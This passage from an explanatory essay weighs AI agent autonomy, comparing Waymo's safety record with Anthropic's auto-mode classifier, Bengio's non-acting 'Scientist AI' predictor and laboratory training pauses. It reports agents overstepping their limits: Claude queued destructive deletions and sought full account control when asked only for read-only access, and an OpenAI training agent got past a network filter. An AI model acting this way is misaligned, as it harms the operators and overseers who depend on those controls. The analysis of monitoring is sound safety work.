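Waymo counts against Mitchell and colleagues' general claim that risk rises as people give up control. It isn't quite a counterexample to the ban they propose, since a driverless taxi doesn't write its own code while it drives.

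### Why agents are harder to compare with people

The IIHS could make this comparison because driving is a bounded task. A taxi may misjudge a junction, but its mistakes are confined to driving. Crashes are visible, and police and insurers already record them. Millions of people drive the same streets, which gives the researchers a human baseline. The researchers also need to know how far the cars have driven. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily, but other companies don't have to, so the IIHS couldn't calculate comparable rates for them.

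The reliability of a general-purpose office agent is hard to measure. It may book travel in the morning and edit contracts in the afternoon, so no single error rate describes it. Some of its mistakes, such as a wrong figure in a spreadsheet, go unnoticed for months. Few employers know how often their staff make the same mistakes. Incident databases don't record how many tasks went well, which would be the equivalent of miles driven in car safety data.

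A narrow agent can meet these conditions. The refund desk has one task, the shop can count the money wrongly paid or withheld, and clerks could settle a random sample of the same claims for comparison. If the agent made fewer costly mistakes than the clerks, the shop would have better grounds for removing the clerks than any general argument about autonomy. It would still have to keep measuring, because a new model could make different mistakes.

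### Wide autonomy under an automated reviewer

Anthropic's best argument for auto mode in programming is that the realistic alternative is an inattentive person. In its tester study, people let through 86% of the dangerous commands, while auto mode's classifier let through 11%. Agents working without prompts might attempt more dangerous commands, but they would have to attempt nearly eight times as many for the classifier to let through more than people do.

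Anthropic also describes three actions that the classifier stopped inside the company. In one, Claude tried to shut down processes on about 2,000 units of running software and queued deletions that would have destroyed training work in progress on hundreds of chips. In another, someone asked Claude for read-only access to billing records, and it tried to assign a role with full control of the account. These examples show that the classifier can prevent serious harm, but that the agent still attempts harmful actions. Anthropic doesn't say how many similar actions got through.

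Anthropic aimed to make auto mode "as safe or safer than an average user clicking through prompts". Waymo's comparison also uses the average person, but the average driver pays some attention, while many of Anthropic's testers apparently didn't. Being safer than those testers doesn't show that auto mode is safe enough for work where a single mistake could ruin a company. Anthropic seems to accept this, because it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. It also left auto mode optional at first for large business customers, to give their administrators time to review the change.

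That advice depends on users recognising a high-stakes change before it happens. An agent that starts on routine work can reach a live database several steps later, after the user has stopped watching.

### A predictor that doesn't act

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal and one of the founders of modern AI, thinks developers should aim for systems that understand the world without acting on it. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) call such a system "Scientist AI". They apply the precautionary principle, which calls for great care when a possible harm is extreme and its likelihood is unknown.

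Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, break agency into the means to act, the pursuit of goals, and intelligence, and want to increase intelligence while limiting the other two. At a refund desk, such a system could estimate the chance that a claim is false, but it wouldn't issue refunds.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) explains how to train such a predictor. Today's models learn to imitate human writing, which may include imitating human drives such as self-preservation, and then learn to produce answers that people reward. The predictor would instead learn to explain its data. For example, a complaint would enter the data as "the customer wrote that the kettle was cracked", and the predictor would separately estimate the probability that the kettle was cracked. Training would not reward the predictor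 for what happens after someone uses its answers, so it would have no direct incentive to manipulate people.

They support this with a bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

To find R, they group possible predictors by training score and take the largest share of dangerous ones in any group. C is the most that training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. If C were a million, the chance could be as high as one in 1,000. They expect R to be tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated false answers, and C to be small because training never rewards such coordination.

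These claims rest on arguments rather than measurements. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), published by LawZero, the nonprofit Bengio founded to build the system, describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions and says the researchers propose experiments to test them. The bound doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or prompt injection. The step that separates claims from facts exists only as a list of requirements.

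The hardest objection to answer is that people want AI systems to do work. A shop that connects a predictor to its payment system has built an agent again, and the bound doesn't establish that the combination is safe. Bengio and his colleagues respond that the predictor could check other agents. An agent would propose each action, the predictor would estimate the chance of specific harms, and ordinary software would block any action whose estimated risk exceeded a set limit. *AI Safety* (2026) treats this check as one component that still needs independent verification and operational controls.

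In that role, Scientist AI would do much the same job as auto mode's classifier. Bengio and Anthropic therefore disagree more about whether today's models are honest enough to replace a human approver than about whether any software could. Canada and Germany are funding work on this question and have committed C$300 million to LawZero, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*.

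### What the laboratories did with their own systems

Developers cut back their own agents' autonomy in 2026, mostly after something went wrong. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused for two weeks some of the training that prepares its latest models for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*. Anthropic's August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes how the company halted outside cyber security tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

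On 20 September an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a network filter and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools, the Press Trust of India reported. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer. On 28 September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

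The August pauses were short, and OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra within a week of restarting its largest run. The company said it would end the September pause only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. By early October, it did not appear to have announced a restart.

These decisions support the cautious positions in one respect. OpenAI's September pause covered tool use inside the company as well as public release, so OpenAI treated a model's ability to act as a hazard even among its own staff. But OpenAI alone decided when to stop and what would count as safe enough to continue. Under a certificate scheme, an outside body would decide what counts as safe enough.

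### Commercial pressure and the cost of delay

A company that pauses alone risks losing customers to one that doesn't. CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* notes that Anthropic recently became the first AI laboratory to sell shares to the public. Anthropic now also has outside shareholders to satisfy, and its products are worth more when they need less supervision. It says auto mode makes its Opus 5 model more practical to leave running for hours, and it has stopped charging many users for the classifier. Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, has agents work overnight and return finished code for review in the morning.

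Anthropic reports that business users who adopted auto mode submit about 25% more code changes. This is weak evidence of a productivity gain, because early adopters may already be more productive, and more changes don't always make better software. Managers can still use the figure in a budget, while the harm prevented by a slower approach is much harder to measure.

National rivalry adds to the pressure. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace in September, and OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk supported him. President Trump rejected the idea because he feared falling behind China, according to the Bulgarian newspaper Стандарт's *Кръстникът на изкуствения интелект със спешен призив*. Sceptics suspect that large companies want regulation because it would make entry more expensive for smaller rivals. Bengio replies that a voluntary slowdown would cost the large companies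 enormous sums. Both could be right if those companies expect to lose more to new rivals than to a slowdown.

Delay can also endanger lives. If Waymo's figures are correct, its cars avoid about 3.1 injury crashes per million miles, so every 100 million miles that people drive instead would lead to about 310 extra injury crashes. This is a strong argument against holding back a system that has already proved safer than people. The argument is much weaker for coding agents, because their users mostly lose output by waiting.

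### Where the positions meet and part

Four criteria explain most of the agreement and disagreement about how much autonomy AI systems should have: whether people can undo a mistake, how much harm it could do, whether anyone would notice it, and how well people do the same job. The answer therefore varies by task.

| Task | Can people undo a mistake? | Largest likely harm | Would anyone notice? | Is the human alternative measured? |
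|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing code in a sealed copy | Yes | Lost time | Usually, in testing or review | Partly |
| Paying refunds of up to £50 | Often | Small per claim | Only if staff sample the claims | It easily could be |
| Changing a live customer database | Only with a separate backup | Loss of the business | Quickly if the service stops, slowly if data is wrong | Rarely |
| Driving a taxi | No | Deaths | Yes | Yes |

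Few people dispute the first row, apart from those who oppose building such agents at all. There is also broad agreement on the third row. Mitchell and colleagues, the six agencies and Anthropic all want a person involved in high-stakes changes to live systems, and Bengio would at least want an independent check.

The taxi is still a good candidate for full autonomy because, although it fails the first two criteria, it does well on the other two. Reversibility is not essential if people have measured the alternative and found it worse. But a lower error rate is not enough. An agent that makes a fifth as many serious mistakes as a person does more harm overall if each mistake is more than five times as harmful. That could easily happen if the agent works faster or has wider access than the person it replaces.

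The positions differ most on monitoring. Anthropic relies on a classifier, while Mitchell and colleagues rely on people who can intervene. The agencies want several overlapping checks, and Bengio distrusts any AI reviewer trained to imitate and please people. The choice of monitoring method matters most for actions such as emailing a customer or merging code that other people will use, where mistakes are hard to undo but rarely ruinous. Few organisations know how often their own staff make such mistakes.
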